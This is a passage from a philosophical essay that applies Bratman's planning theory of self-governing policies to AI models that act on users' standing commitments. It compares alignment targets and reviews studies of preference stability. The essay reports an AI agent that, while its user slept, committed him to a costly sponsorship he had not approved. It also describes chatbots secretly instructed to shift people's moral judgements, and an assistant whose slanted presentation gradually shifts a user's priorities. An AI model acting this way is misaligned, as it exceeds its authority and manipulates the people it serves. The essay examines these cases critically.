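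Bratman has some room to accommodate Tomas, because he allows for what he calls quasi-policies, such as an ideal of citizenship, which lead a person to give weight to some desires and discount others. A quasi-policy involves no intention, so acting against it is not inconsistent in the way that acting against a policy is. Tomas may have an ideal of friendship of this kind. But if every settled concern counts as a quasi-policy, the theory will fit Tomas only because it is no longer mainly about policies.

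Other philosophers think something other than self-governing policies speaks for the person. According to Franklin, Agnieszka Jaworska accepts Bratman's strategy but argues that people identify with what they care about, partly so that the account can include small children and people with Alzheimer's disease, who may lack the capacity for higher-order attitudes. Hadisi (2024) holds that an action is autonomous because of practical understanding, not because it follows from the person's policies and plans.

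Franklin offers his own counterexample for readers who suspect that a policy always lies in the background. Kevin is torn over whether to devote his summer to philosophy or to his family. He has no doubt that he cares about both and is conflicted only about the summer. Then, in a moment of awakening, he judges that it would be best to give the summer to his family, and he decides to do so because of that judgement. Franklin thinks the decision is plainly Kevin's own, although Kevin was not satisfied beforehand with any policy that supported it. If Bratman dropped the satisfaction condition to include Kevin, he would risk counting people as identified with policies from which they are alienated.

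Franklin argues that anyone who explains a person's decisions by the attitudes that cause them needs an attitude with which Kevin already identified before he decided, so it does not help them to say that he identifies with his family's claim in the act of deciding. This is a serious problem for a theory of every decision that is truly someone's own. But as Millgram notes, Bratman offers only a model of one way in which people govern themselves, and he leaves open that there are others. Bratman can therefore accept that policies are not necessary for self-government, as Kevin and Tomas show.

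Millgram takes the point much further with a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to accept his doctoral supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when he makes big decisions, and to keep politics out of his career. Within a few years he has lost his post and has to wear a star. His supervisor tells him that things are bound to improve, and the rumours about what happens to people after their arrest are outlandish. All his policies favour staying, but his life depends on dropping them. Millgram says that if he drops them and flees, he is thinking for himself, and that it would be absurd to call this less his own act than following his supervisor's advice.

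Bratman says that policies are open to rational revision, and a person can revise each in the light of others until they have eventually revised them all. Millgram objects that this works only if some remaining policy calls for revision in the person's present circumstances. A policy applies only under certain conditions, and nobody can write conditions for what they could not have anticipated. Philosophers tend to respond with a catch-all policy, such as stopping to look and listen in an emergency, but the person must still recognise the emergency, and stopping is the right response only to some emergencies. Millgram adds that artificial intelligence researchers in the 1980s searched for a set of rules that would cover every situation, and gave up.

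Millgram concludes from this that a human life can be segmented without being a failure. People master an occupation or social role, learn its standards, and then sometimes have to leave it for another. Each stretch may have its own policies, but no policy connects one stretch to the next. A philosopher who leaves the profession gives up many of the policies he had as a philosopher, often for reasons that did not count under those policies. Most theories treat unity as both normal and ideal for an agent, and Millgram thinks they are wrong on both counts.

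The argument shows that a policy can go on operating after the conditions in which it made sense have gone. It doesn't show that policies lack authority within a segment, where Millgram himself says they are suitable guides because circumstances are stable enough for planning. The professor's rule about rumours reflected where he stood on faculty gossip, but he had not considered deportation when he adopted it, so it is poor evidence of where he stood on that.

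### Divided and severe policies

Many people live by different policies in different places. In Millgram's example, an employee has a policy of being professional at work, another of being much more domestic at home, and a third of switching from the first to the second on the way home. The first two policies meet the satisfaction condition because they apply to different situations, so neither challenges the other.

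Policies for different parts of life can conflict when both apply. Suppose a manager gives frankness great weight at work and little at home, where she puts people's feelings first. Her brother joins the company, and over lunch on Saturday he asks what she thought of his first presentation, which was poor. Under one policy she should be frank, and under the other gentle, and she is satisfied with neither as a guide to this question. On Bratman's account, she has no settled standpoint on it. That seems correct, because she doesn't yet know what sort of answer she can stand behind. It is much less plausible that the clash also strips both policies of authority on Monday, when she reviews a stranger's work. The condition that she be satisfied with a policy should therefore apply to one question at a time.

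This reading also weakens an objection that Millgram makes about childhood. Children copy their policies from parents, friends and television, so those policies can't be expected to be consistent. If people have to sort them out for themselves, the account already assumes that some of their choices are their own, which is what it was supposed to explain. If they can't sort them out, hardly anyone will be satisfied with a policy. But if the condition applies to one question at a time, a person needs to be free of conflict only on that question and may be conflicted about others. Millgram also mentions the Romantics' worry that people mature through conflict between their attitudes, so that a fully satisfied personality would stop growing. But a person who is satisfied with a policy about revenge can still be dissatisfied with one about work, which leaves plenty of room to grow.

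A more troubling weakness of satisfaction is that it can be too easy to achieve. Suppose Daniel's father treated tiredness as an excuse, and Daniel has a policy of giving his own tiredness no weight when anybody wants something from him. The policy has guided him for thirty years, and he has no other policy that conflicts with it. By Bratman's test it speaks for him, yet on some evenings it feels to him like a punishment he has to endure.

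A person can stand behind a policy that is bad for him, and Daniel does if he honestly thinks that his tiredness doesn't matter. A friend who wants to help would then have to argue with him, and couldn't claim that the real Daniel already agreed with her.

Suppose instead that Daniel thinks his tiredness matters as much as anyone else's, but keeps discounting it because he always has. Then the policy conflicts with his own judgement and doesn't speak for him. It still meets Bratman's satisfaction condition, which requires only that no other policy of his challenge it. Bratman could reply that Daniel has an ideal of fairness that includes himself, and that this ideal is a quasi-policy strong enough to challenge the first. If Daniel has no such ideal, the theory needs the veto suggested by the honour code. If he has formed no judgement and merely resents the policy on bad evenings, his resentment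 alone can't settle where he stands.

### Sufficient, necessary, or good evidence

If a person's considered judgement can veto a policy, Bratman's claim that self-governing policies are sufficient to speak for the person is defensible. When a policy about reasons actually guides someone's deliberation, no rival policy or ideal opposes it on the question, and it doesn't contradict their considered judgement, it is hard to see what more they would have to do to stand behind it. This is a weaker conclusion than the Lockean argument was meant to establish, because a policy's authority no longer follows simply from its place in the person's identity. The claim that such policies are necessary fails. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sympathetically suggests that Bratman is tempted to make a single structure explain autonomy, identification, valuing and much else, when several overlapping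 structures may explain them together.

That makes policies good evidence of what people endorse, with some limits. A policy covers cases that haven't happened yet, so the nurse's policy about pay is evidence about next month's shifts in a way that one refusal would not be. But the lack of a policy is weak evidence that someone doesn't endorse an action, since Tomas had none and still stood behind what he did. People can also misdescribe the policies that guide them. Millgram describes a writer whose policy is never to start until he has sharpened his pencils, made coffee, read all the relevant literature and reorganised his files. The writer may sincerely think of this as thoroughness, but the policy stops him from writing. Bratman excludes such cases by requiring that a policy's content match its real function, though the writer himself may be unable to check whether it does.

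## What an assistant that tracks policies would do

If self-governing policies are good evidence of what people endorse, an AI assistant could go by them when a person's wants conflict. An assistant that treats these policies as its main evidence of what someone endorses is a policy-tracking assistant. The argument for building one has four premises:

1. Where what a person stands behind differs from what merely moves them, an assistant should serve what they stand behind.
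2. A person's self-governing policies are good evidence of what they stand behind.
3. These policies change more slowly than momentary wants, so what an assistant learns about them in March is still a good guide in June.
4. An assistant can observe these policies, or ask about them, accurately enough to act on them.

If all this is true, an assistant should rely on a person's policies more than on other signs of what they endorse. It would still need the other signs, because people like Tomas have few policies.

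The argument for tracking policies depends on two empirical claims, that policies last and that an assistant can detect them. An account of identification cannot establish either one; only evidence can. Bratman's norm of stability concerns what planners ought to do, and actual people may reconsider their policies every weekend. A policy can also guide the nurse's thinking for years and leave little trace in her messages. If policies were as changeable as appetites, learning them would be wasted effort. If an assistant kept mistaking habits for policies, the nurse would be better off with one that simply did what she asked.

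The claim that an assistant should serve what a person stands behind is a moral one. It is most plausible when the person has told the assistant about her policy, because she usually wants the assistant to take it into account. It is less plausible when the assistant has inferred the policy from her emails. A critic might point out that a waiter does nothing wrong when he brings dessert to a customer who has sworn off sugar, but the waiter doesn't know about the resolution and the customer hasn't asked him to consider it.

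### Three ways to respect a policy

Respecting a policy can mean not undermining it, acting within it, or helping the person keep it.

An assistant can undermine policies without knowing what they are. In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) uses Bratman's planning theory to work out how this could happen. He lists six ways an adversary could reduce someone's agency: making their actions fail, spoiling their planning, steering their desires and goals, convincing them that what they want is out of reach, damaging their ability to form true beliefs, or leaving them with only bad options. Swarup adds that these things also happen without malice, as when people who accept an AI system's advice uncritically end up with worse plans.

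The list is a useful guide to what an assistant should avoid, but it omits a method that matters for policies about reasons, which is influencing someone through the order in which accurate information is presented. Suppose the nurse's assistant reports every shift offer accurately but always mentions the pay first and the lost evening last. The nurse has no false beliefs and keeps all her options, yet over time she may give the pay more weight than she means to. Swarup also argues that the planning theory should include self-monitoring, since people who can't detect an attack on their agency will keep making new plans that fail. The nurse would find this kind of attack very hard to detect.

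When an assistant makes choices on someone's behalf, it acts within that person's policies. If the nurse asks it to book a boiler repair, it doesn't offer the engineer Thursday evening as free time. It gives considerations the weight she gives them, where it would otherwise have to use its own weights or somebody else's.

Helping someone keep a policy goes further than acting within it, because the assistant then tries to affect what the person does. It might mute the hospital's messages in the evening, or remind the nurse of her policy when she is about to accept a shift. Many people have a policy and want no help with it, such as dieters who don't want friends to comment on what they eat. So an assistant should avoid undermining anyone's policies, act within those it knows about, and help to enforce a policy only when the person has asked it to. Ruth asked for this help when she told her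 assistant not to show her the inbox.

### Working through a request

Suppose the nurse has told her assistant about her policy on pay and evenings. On the morning the large bill arrives, she asks it to accept Thursday's shift so that she can pay the bill.

The assistant first looks for a policy that applies. Her policy applies because the shift would take an evening when her daughter is at home. The assistant then checks for an exception. Last month she counted pay in full for one week because the rent was due in two days. This bill isn't due for four weeks and she hasn't mentioned suspending the policy, so an exception is possible but not obvious.

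Next it collects the options and filters out those that conflict with her plans. The hospital's website lists three shifts that would help with the bill, on Thursday evening, Thursday night and Saturday morning. She is taking her daughter to the dentist at eight on Friday, so the assistant drops the night shift without weighing its pay. Filtering saves effort, as it did in the design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack. But the nurse can't correct a mistake about an option she never sees, so the assistant should mention a well-paid shift it has dropped.

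It then applies the nurse's weights to the remaining options. Her daughter has a swimming lesson on Saturday morning, so the nurse would miss little time with her then.

| Option | Pay | Time lost with daughter | Today's pull | Her policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | +8 | −6 | 8 − 3 = +5 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Saturday morning | +5 | −1 | 5 − 0.5 = +4.5 | 2.5 − 1 = +1.5 |

This morning Thursday attracts her slightly more than Saturday. By her own weights, Saturday is worth taking and Thursday isn't.

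She has nevertheless told the assistant to accept Thursday, and it shouldn't quietly do something else. It can accept at once or ask her first. If she has made an exception and is counting pay in full, the shift is worth 8 − 6 = +2 to her. If she hasn't, it is worth −2. Let *q* be the chance that she hasn't, and suppose that the annoyance of being asked is worth −0.3 to her. Accepting at once is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 2*q* on average. Asking is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 0.3, because she will turn the shift down if there is no exception. Asking is therefore better when 2*q* is more than 0.3, so when the chance that she hasn't made an exception is above 15 per cent. The assistant should mention the Saturday shift and the date when the bill is due, ask whether she still wants Thursday, and accept if she does.

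This calculation assumes that the nurse's answer will reflect her policy, but she will give it on the same morning and under the same pull. If the question includes the relevant facts, she has a chance to apply her own weights, but she may not. An assistant also can't ask about everything, because she would then be doing the work she wanted to hand over.

### What rival targets would recommend

Developers could choose a different alignment target, and the same request shows how the main candidates differ.

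| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it does about Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | Her words this morning | Accepts |
| Momentary approval | The reply she would rate highest now | Accepts, perhaps praising her for dealing with the bill |
| Inferred preference | Her past choices | Depends on her record |
| Wellbeing | A view of what is good for her | Depends on whether that view puts debt or family time first |
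| Later endorsement | What she will think at a later date | Depends on the date, and on what changes her mind before then |
| Policies held now | The weights she is committed to | Mentions Saturday and asks |

The great advantage of following literal instructions is that the nurse can predict what the assistant will do. An assistant that aimed at her wellbeing could protect her from a policy that was ruining her, but only by relying on somebody's theory of how she ought to live, which she might reject.

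Using momentary approval as a substitute for a person's goals assumes that people like the replies that help them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) tested this assumption where help could be measured directly. In the study, 126 people worked on a set of 300 maths and trivia questions, each with two plans written by a language model. These plans were step-by-step instructions for finding the answer, not commitments in Bratman's sense. Participants chose the plan they expected to help them more. They then received one of the two at random, a step at a time, and had three minutes to answer using a calculator or a search tool. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts. A plan counted as more helpful if people using it answered more accurately and quickly, after adjusting for differences in skill.

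The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0 per cent of maths questions and 55.7 per cent of trivia questions, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would give for either. Participants generally did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so differences between individuals didn't explain this result. In one question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, and participants had to find her average number of three-pointers from her other shots. Most preferred the plan that worked with the season's total, but only 30 per cent of those who used it got the answer right, compared with everyone who used the plan that worked game by game.

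Balepur and colleagues also tested six reward models, which agreed with the participants' preferences in 53 to 67 per cent of cases and picked the more helpful plan in only 51 to 60 per cent. Newer models might do better, but the finding about people doesn't depend on the reward models. That finding is fairly damaging to the case for relying on momentary approval, since the participants wanted a right answer quickly and still couldn't tell which plan would get them one. The study doesn't show that policies would do better. Its tasks took minutes and had correct answers, whereas the nurse's difficulty is how much weight to give two good things. Balepur and colleagues also warn that an assistant trained only on what helps could become paternalistic.

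### The case against preferences

An assistant could instead infer the nurse's preferences from everything she has done. The usual method assumes that people choose what they prefer, with some random error. If *U*(*c*) is the value of option *c* to her, the probability that she chooses it is proportional to exp(β*U*(*c*)), where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose she has accepted three of the last ten evening shifts. Then β(*U*(accept) − *U*(decline)) is ln(3/7), about −0.85, and the assistant concludes that she mildly prefers to decline.

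Another nurse with the same record might have no policy and accept shifts whenever she feels restless. The assistant would give both nurses the same score, although the first took her three shifts only in weeks when the rent was due. A modeller could find this pattern by adding rent dates to the data, but would first have to suspect that rent was among her reasons.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weakness is fundamental. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is not the most basic thing to align an assistant with. A single scale of value also assumes that people can always compare their options, but they can't rank some of them. Preferences formed in one context often fail to carry over to another. For instance, a rater comparing two replies is usually judging how well they follow an instruction,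 and her judgement is little evidence of what would be good for her life.

Preferences also change. If the nurse changes hers because she has learned something, an assistant can try to serve the better-informed preference. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values can drift, or change because they choose a new way of life, and then the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. People's preferences also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. The preferences alone don't determine which set an assistant should serve.

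They propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead, which society would have to work out collectively. They suggest that such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to them, and recognise that their values can take priority over an immediate request. It would also respect other people, so it might refuse to help with a harmful policy however firmly the user held it.

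An assistant that tracks policies fits within this ideal, and policies can guide it when a person has no preference to infer. Sartre's young man may be unable to rank his mother's needs against those of the Free French, but once he adopts a policy, the assistant can follow it. But the argument about change also applies to policies. Daniel's policy of ignoring his own tiredness came from his father, and an assistant that followed it would be serving an adaptation to a hard childhood. Policies are better evidence than preferences, but their origins can still be a reason to question them.

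### Endorsement at a later date

One way to avoid relying on what someone thinks now is to ask what they will think afterwards. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this as one of several constraints on an AI system. They describe a person's preferences as a state, θ, that changes over time, partly because of the system. It has four layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments such as plans and standards, and abstract values. A trajectory, τ, is the whole sequence of events from the start of the interaction to its end at time *T*, including the person's preferences and beliefs and the system's actions. Their formula for reflective endorsement is:

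J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole trajectory, judged by θ_T, their preferences at the end. It is high if they would then prefer that some readily available change had been made. The system must keep J_refl within a set tolerance. Kanwal and Tran call this measure "horizon-relative" because the result depends on when the trajectory ends.

The formula can conflict badly with the nurse's present policy. Suppose her assistant keeps presenting shifts in a flattering light, and the weight she gives to evenings falls by 0.01 a week, reaching 0.6 after forty weeks. A Thursday shift is then worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.6 × 6 = +0.4 to her, so she is satisfied when she looks back on all the shifts she took, and D_refl is about zero. By the weights she had at the start, each of those shifts was worth −2 to her.

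Kanwal and Tran anticipate this sort of problem and limit the assistant's influence. They compare the person's preferences at each step with what they would have been under some baseline, add up the differences, and require the sum to stay within a budget. If the nurse's weight would otherwise have stayed at 1, the weekly differences are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.40, which add up to 8.2. The limit stops the drift only if the budget is smaller than that. They leave both the budget and the baseline open, and say that choosing them involves moral judgements.

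Later endorsement has one advantage, because people learn things over time. The nurse may discover in June that her daughter would rather spend Thursdays at a friend's house. But that only changes the facts to which she applies her weights, and a policy-tracking assistant can get most of this advantage by helping her find out sooner. When her weights themselves change, her later standpoint has no automatic authority over her earlier one. A later judgement is good evidence about a policy if the person reached it with better information and the assistant didn't bring it about.

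### Fitting the assistant's plans to the person's

When the nurse leaves the details of a task open, the assistant has to make its own smaller plans to complete it. Suppose they settle on the Saturday shift, and the assistant also moves money out of her holiday savings to pay the bill sooner. Both steps help with the bill, but she was going to book the holiday this weekend. Her plans and the assistant's don't mesh, because they can't all succeed.

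*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies Bratman's account of shared activity to legal disputes over AI agents. On that account, people who act together intend to reach the goal through each other's contributions, adjust to each other as they go, and know these things about each other. Yao doesn't think AI systems meet these conditions, but they imitate them well enough that users relax their supervision, and harm can follow when the imitation breaks down.

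One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 newspaper report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman and the agent shared for getting him in, or a route the agent chose without proposing it to him.

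The agent pursued the goal that Heyneman had given it, but it had no estimate of how much he valued that goal compared with money. A person's weights matter most in the choice of means, because people usually leave that choice open. For its plans to mesh with the user's, an assistant must therefore check each step against the user's other plans as well as the immediate goal, and choose between possible steps by the user's weights. It must also tell the user before it makes a commitment that they couldn't easily undo. Yao's proposed legal standard for a "Reasonable Agent" includes checking constraints and keeping logs, which would help courts find the point where an agent left the plan.

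### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, comes close to the idea of a standpoint. Anthropic wants Claude to pay attention to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Caring about wellbeing includes giving weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". Anthropic also writes that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said that they want to improve.

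Anthropic's list doesn't include a user's standing policies. The closest item is unstated standards, such as a programmer's wish to stay in one programming language, but these needn't be commitments. The person who wants to improve has something more like a policy, but Anthropic describes it as a desire. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh these things sensibly, but the list doesn't settle what Claude should do when a user's wish to improve conflicts with a request for the finished code.

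OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for OpenAI's models, is organized mainly around a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. It also asks the assistant to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions where appropriate. The ranking doesn't include policies as such or take reflective endorsement into account. When two instructions from the same user conflict, the assistant follows the later one.

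That rule is sensible for most conversations, because people often correct themselves. For Ruth it gives the wrong result, or at least gives it too quickly. Her midnight request came later, so it replaces the instruction she wrote to deal with such requests. The ranking also covers only instructions in the current conversation, so the one from last week would count only if the product had carried it over.

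OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the ranking by appealing to human autonomy. The company wants its models to follow applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. This appeal to autonomy is a serious objection to a policy-tracking assistant, which needs some discretion to decide whether a request breaks a policy or makes an exception to it. It needs less discretion than an assistant that targets the user's wellbeing, because the user sets the standard, but a clumsy assistant could still use that discretion to overrule her. Published rules are also only a rough guide to behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

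Developers could handle Ruth's case by letting users mark an instruction as one that governs later requests and say how it can be suspended. The nurse's case is harder, because people rarely write down how much their evenings should count.

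## Whether policies are more stable than momentary wants

The case for tracking policies assumes they are more stable than the wants they govern. "Stable" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The nurse's policy about pay is persistent if she still holds it months later. It is consistent if she gives the same account of it however the assistant words the question. It is resistant if talking to the assistant doesn't change it.

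Holding a policy is also different from acting on it. If the nurse takes three extra shifts in a bad month and regrets each one, her policy may have been stable even though her behaviour was not. She could keep declining shifts from habit after she stopped caring about her free evenings.

### What an intention gives reason to expect

We have reason to expect policies to persist even before looking at any data, because an intention, unlike a desire, settles a question. If Ruth wants to see her inbox at ten, doesn't at eleven, and does again at midnight, nothing is wrong with her desires. But if she adopted and dropped her rule on the same schedule, we would doubt that she had a rule at all.

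Bratman's norm of stability doesn't show that people's rules last, since people can break it. The argument can also make the claim that policies are stable true by definition, by counting only commitments that last as policies. An assistant would still have to work out which announced rules are policies in that sense, so the practical question is how long announced rules last. Someone who sets their phone in January to block social media after nine may have adopted a policy, or may only have had a strong wish that evening.

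### Rules that weaken

Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, studied people who had announced a rule of this kind. They were users of HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Users choose the sites, and the extension intervenes when they visit one. An easy intervention might show a timer at the top of the page, and a hard one might close the tab after a countdown. Harder interventions saved more time. The median Facebook visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention and 135 seconds with a hard one.

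When 8,372 users installed the browser extension HabitLab, they chose how difficult its interventions should be. Most wanted some intervention, and "no intervention" was the least popular answer. HabitLab then prompted them to choose again as they visited the sites they wanted to use less. Among the 1,240 users who answered at least 200 times, 73 per cent were choosing no intervention by the 200th answer. That figure leaves out everyone who had removed the extension before then.

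In a separate study with 644 users, HabitLab also asked whether it should raise the question again at the next visit or in an hour, a day or a week. Users most often chose no intervention now and another question at the next visit, although someone who had given up would sensibly choose a week. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that these users wanted to enjoy the visit without admitting that they had abandoned their goal, like a dieter who promises to start again tomorrow.

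If that is right, the users' expectation of returning to their rule did persist. But expecting to return is weaker than intending to. An intention would commit them to taking some step towards returning, but most of those who had settled into choosing no intervention only occasionally chose anything else.

Some users may instead have installed HabitLab to get through a deadline and stopped needing it, or come to find the interventions themselves distracting. Others may have valued the question as a reminder, although visits were no shorter when it appeared. The logs don't distinguish people who revised their rule from people who kept failing to follow it, so the 73 per cent probably includes both.

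The study also suggests that momentary wants are fairly stable. Kovacs and colleagues calculated how often a system would be right if it assumed users would repeat their last answer. It would be right 96.1 per cent of the time if it asked at most once an hour, 94.7 per cent if it asked at most once a day, and 92.8 per cent if it asked at most once a week. If changes of mind accumulated steadily, accuracy should have fallen much more over the longer gaps. Most departures from a user's usual answer were therefore probably brief, or came from a small group of changeable users.

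Once the wish to browse without interference took hold, it was very stable, and for many users it outlasted the resolution it replaced. A want that returns at every visit can be as stable as a policy. An assistant that looked for these users' most stable attitude would have concluded that it should let them browse.

### Values and resolutions

Psychologists have tracked people's values over much longer periods than researchers have tracked the use of browser extensions. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and one representative of the population. They found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. Most studies that follow the same adults over time are shorter, covering three months to three years, and mostly rely on convenience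 samples, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, which draws on a 12-year panel, describes adult values as relatively stable and lists possible causes of change, including economic crises, physical ageing, and events such as becoming a parent or retiring.

These studies measure how important people consider broad values such as security or achievement. The nurse could rank her family above achievement for thirty years and still revise the weight she gives to evening pay five times as her daughter grows up. Stable values are therefore only indirect evidence that policies are stable. They suggest that the concerns behind a policy usually last, and the list of causes can help an assistant judge when to doubt a policy it has stored.

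The evidence on resolutions is more relevant here but covers a much shorter period. In early 2026, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made New Year's resolutions (*Optimized but Unowned*, 2026). All wrote a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own, and the rest retyped three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflection. Two weeks later, 332 of them returned.

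Among participants who had written their own goals, average commitment fell only slightly over two weeks, from 6.05 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. Yet only 72.8 per cent had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of their three goals. One step is a low bar, and the participants reported their own steps. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the goals would have lasted until June. Moreover, a goal such as running a race is not a policy about what to count as a reason.

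*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that people act against intentions they still have. It describes an assistant that asks people what they mean to do at their computer, checks the screen against the answer, and sends a gentle notification when they drift. In a three-week test with 22 people, a language model estimated that participants were off task for about six minutes an hour with the assistant (a ratio of 0.104) and ten with a simple reminder (0.166). The notifications only pointed out the drift, which would have had little effect on someone who had dropped the intention. A departure from a policy is therefore not always evidence that the person has given the policy up.

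### Asking the same question differently

An assistant usually learns about a policy by asking, and the answer can depend on how it asks. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the two rates described the same outcomes. People's expressed preferences also vary with whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that people often form a preference when asked for it, so the asking itself influences the preference.

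Policies should be more stable than preferences, because someone who has already settled a question can recall the answer instead of constructing one. But timing still matters. Kanwal and Tran also describe present bias, in which people plan to wait for a better reward while both rewards are distant, then take the smaller one when it is within reach. HabitLab's users chose some intervention when they were thinking about their browsing in general, but came to refuse it when Facebook was about to open. If the assistant asks the nurse on a quiet Sunday about evening shifts, and asks again on the morning a large bill arrives, it may get two different answers, both sincere.

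Experiments on choice blindness raise a harder problem. In these experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for a different one, then ask the person to explain it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did this with a paper survey on moral questions, using a conjuring trick to reverse the meaning of some statements after participants had rated them. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

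A fluent defence of a position is therefore poor evidence that the person already held it. If the assistant recorded the nurse's weights the wrong way round and read them back to her, she might accept them and explain why they were right. But the experiment doesn't show that people have no settled views, because participants may have trusted what was on the paper over their memory, and some may have had no opinion until they took the survey. Someone who has followed a policy for years has more to check a record against, since the nurse can remember which shifts she turned down and why.

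How firmly someone holds an attitude seems to affect how stable it is. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing an option changes how much people like it mainly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. This is awkward for Bratman's account, because policies have their most distinctive role where a person's judgement leaves a question open. Before Sartre's young man commits himself, the way a friend words the question might influence whether he joins the Free French or stays with his mother. Once he has adopted a policy and made sacrifices for it, the wording should matter much less. Policies are likely to become more consistent as people act on them, though the choice-blindness experiment doesn't test this. A policy that someone made yesterday, in answer to an assistant's question, may be little more consistent than a preference.

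### Influence from the assistant

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, observe that alignment research has usually treated people's preferences as stable, defined in advance, and unaffected by their interactions with the system. They argue that preferences are none of these things, and that researchers have done surprisingly little to measure how interacting with AI changes them. Several experiments in 2026 began to measure these changes.

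Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested conversations that were not meant to persuade anyone. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where a partner doesn't want to live. After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to help them think and never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

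Rahman and colleagues scored each participant as their average rating for values that concern one's own interests minus their average rating for values that concern other people and social order. All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups had moved towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), mainly through a greater emphasis on achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

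Some of the effect may come from extra time to think, because the conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading. The participants were also advising strangers and had nothing at stake. Still, a change that lasts fifteen minutes is long enough for someone to accept an extra shift. If the nurse talks Thursday over with her assistant, her priorities may change just when she is deciding. How much participants liked the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities changed. This is a good reason for an assistant to rely on a policy that the nurse stated before the conversation. Rahman and colleagues suggest that systems which ask people about their values should do so before an exchange, or check again later.

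The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5. The table gives the average ratings for participants who completed the follow-up about two weeks later.

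| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. One weakness of the design is that the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them, and the neutral ratings began near the middle, where drift would hardly show. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the sample was small and the result needs repeating. They also found no consistent lasting change in how severely participants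 would punish the acts, so the influence on one judgement didn't reliably spread to a closely related one.

Commitments may be harder for a chatbot to produce than judgements. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) compared five chatbots that helped people set personal goals. Guidance and feedback improved people's goals and plans, but didn't increase their commitment or intention to act. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, independent raters judged the AI-written goals to be much better formed than the ones people wrote themselves. Yet participants felt less ownership of the AI-written goals (4.19 against 6.22 out of seven), and after two weeks only 46.6 per cent had acted on at least two of them. If an assistant drafts a policy about evenings and the nurse clicks "agree", the assistant shouldn't assume that she has committed to that policy.

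None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of a rule they already lived by. They show that a chatbot can change people's reported values and moral judgements, but can't easily give them a new commitment. We don't know whether a person's existing policies would resist a persuasive assistant, and it would be unwise to design an assistant on the assumption that they would.

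### Stability and rigidity

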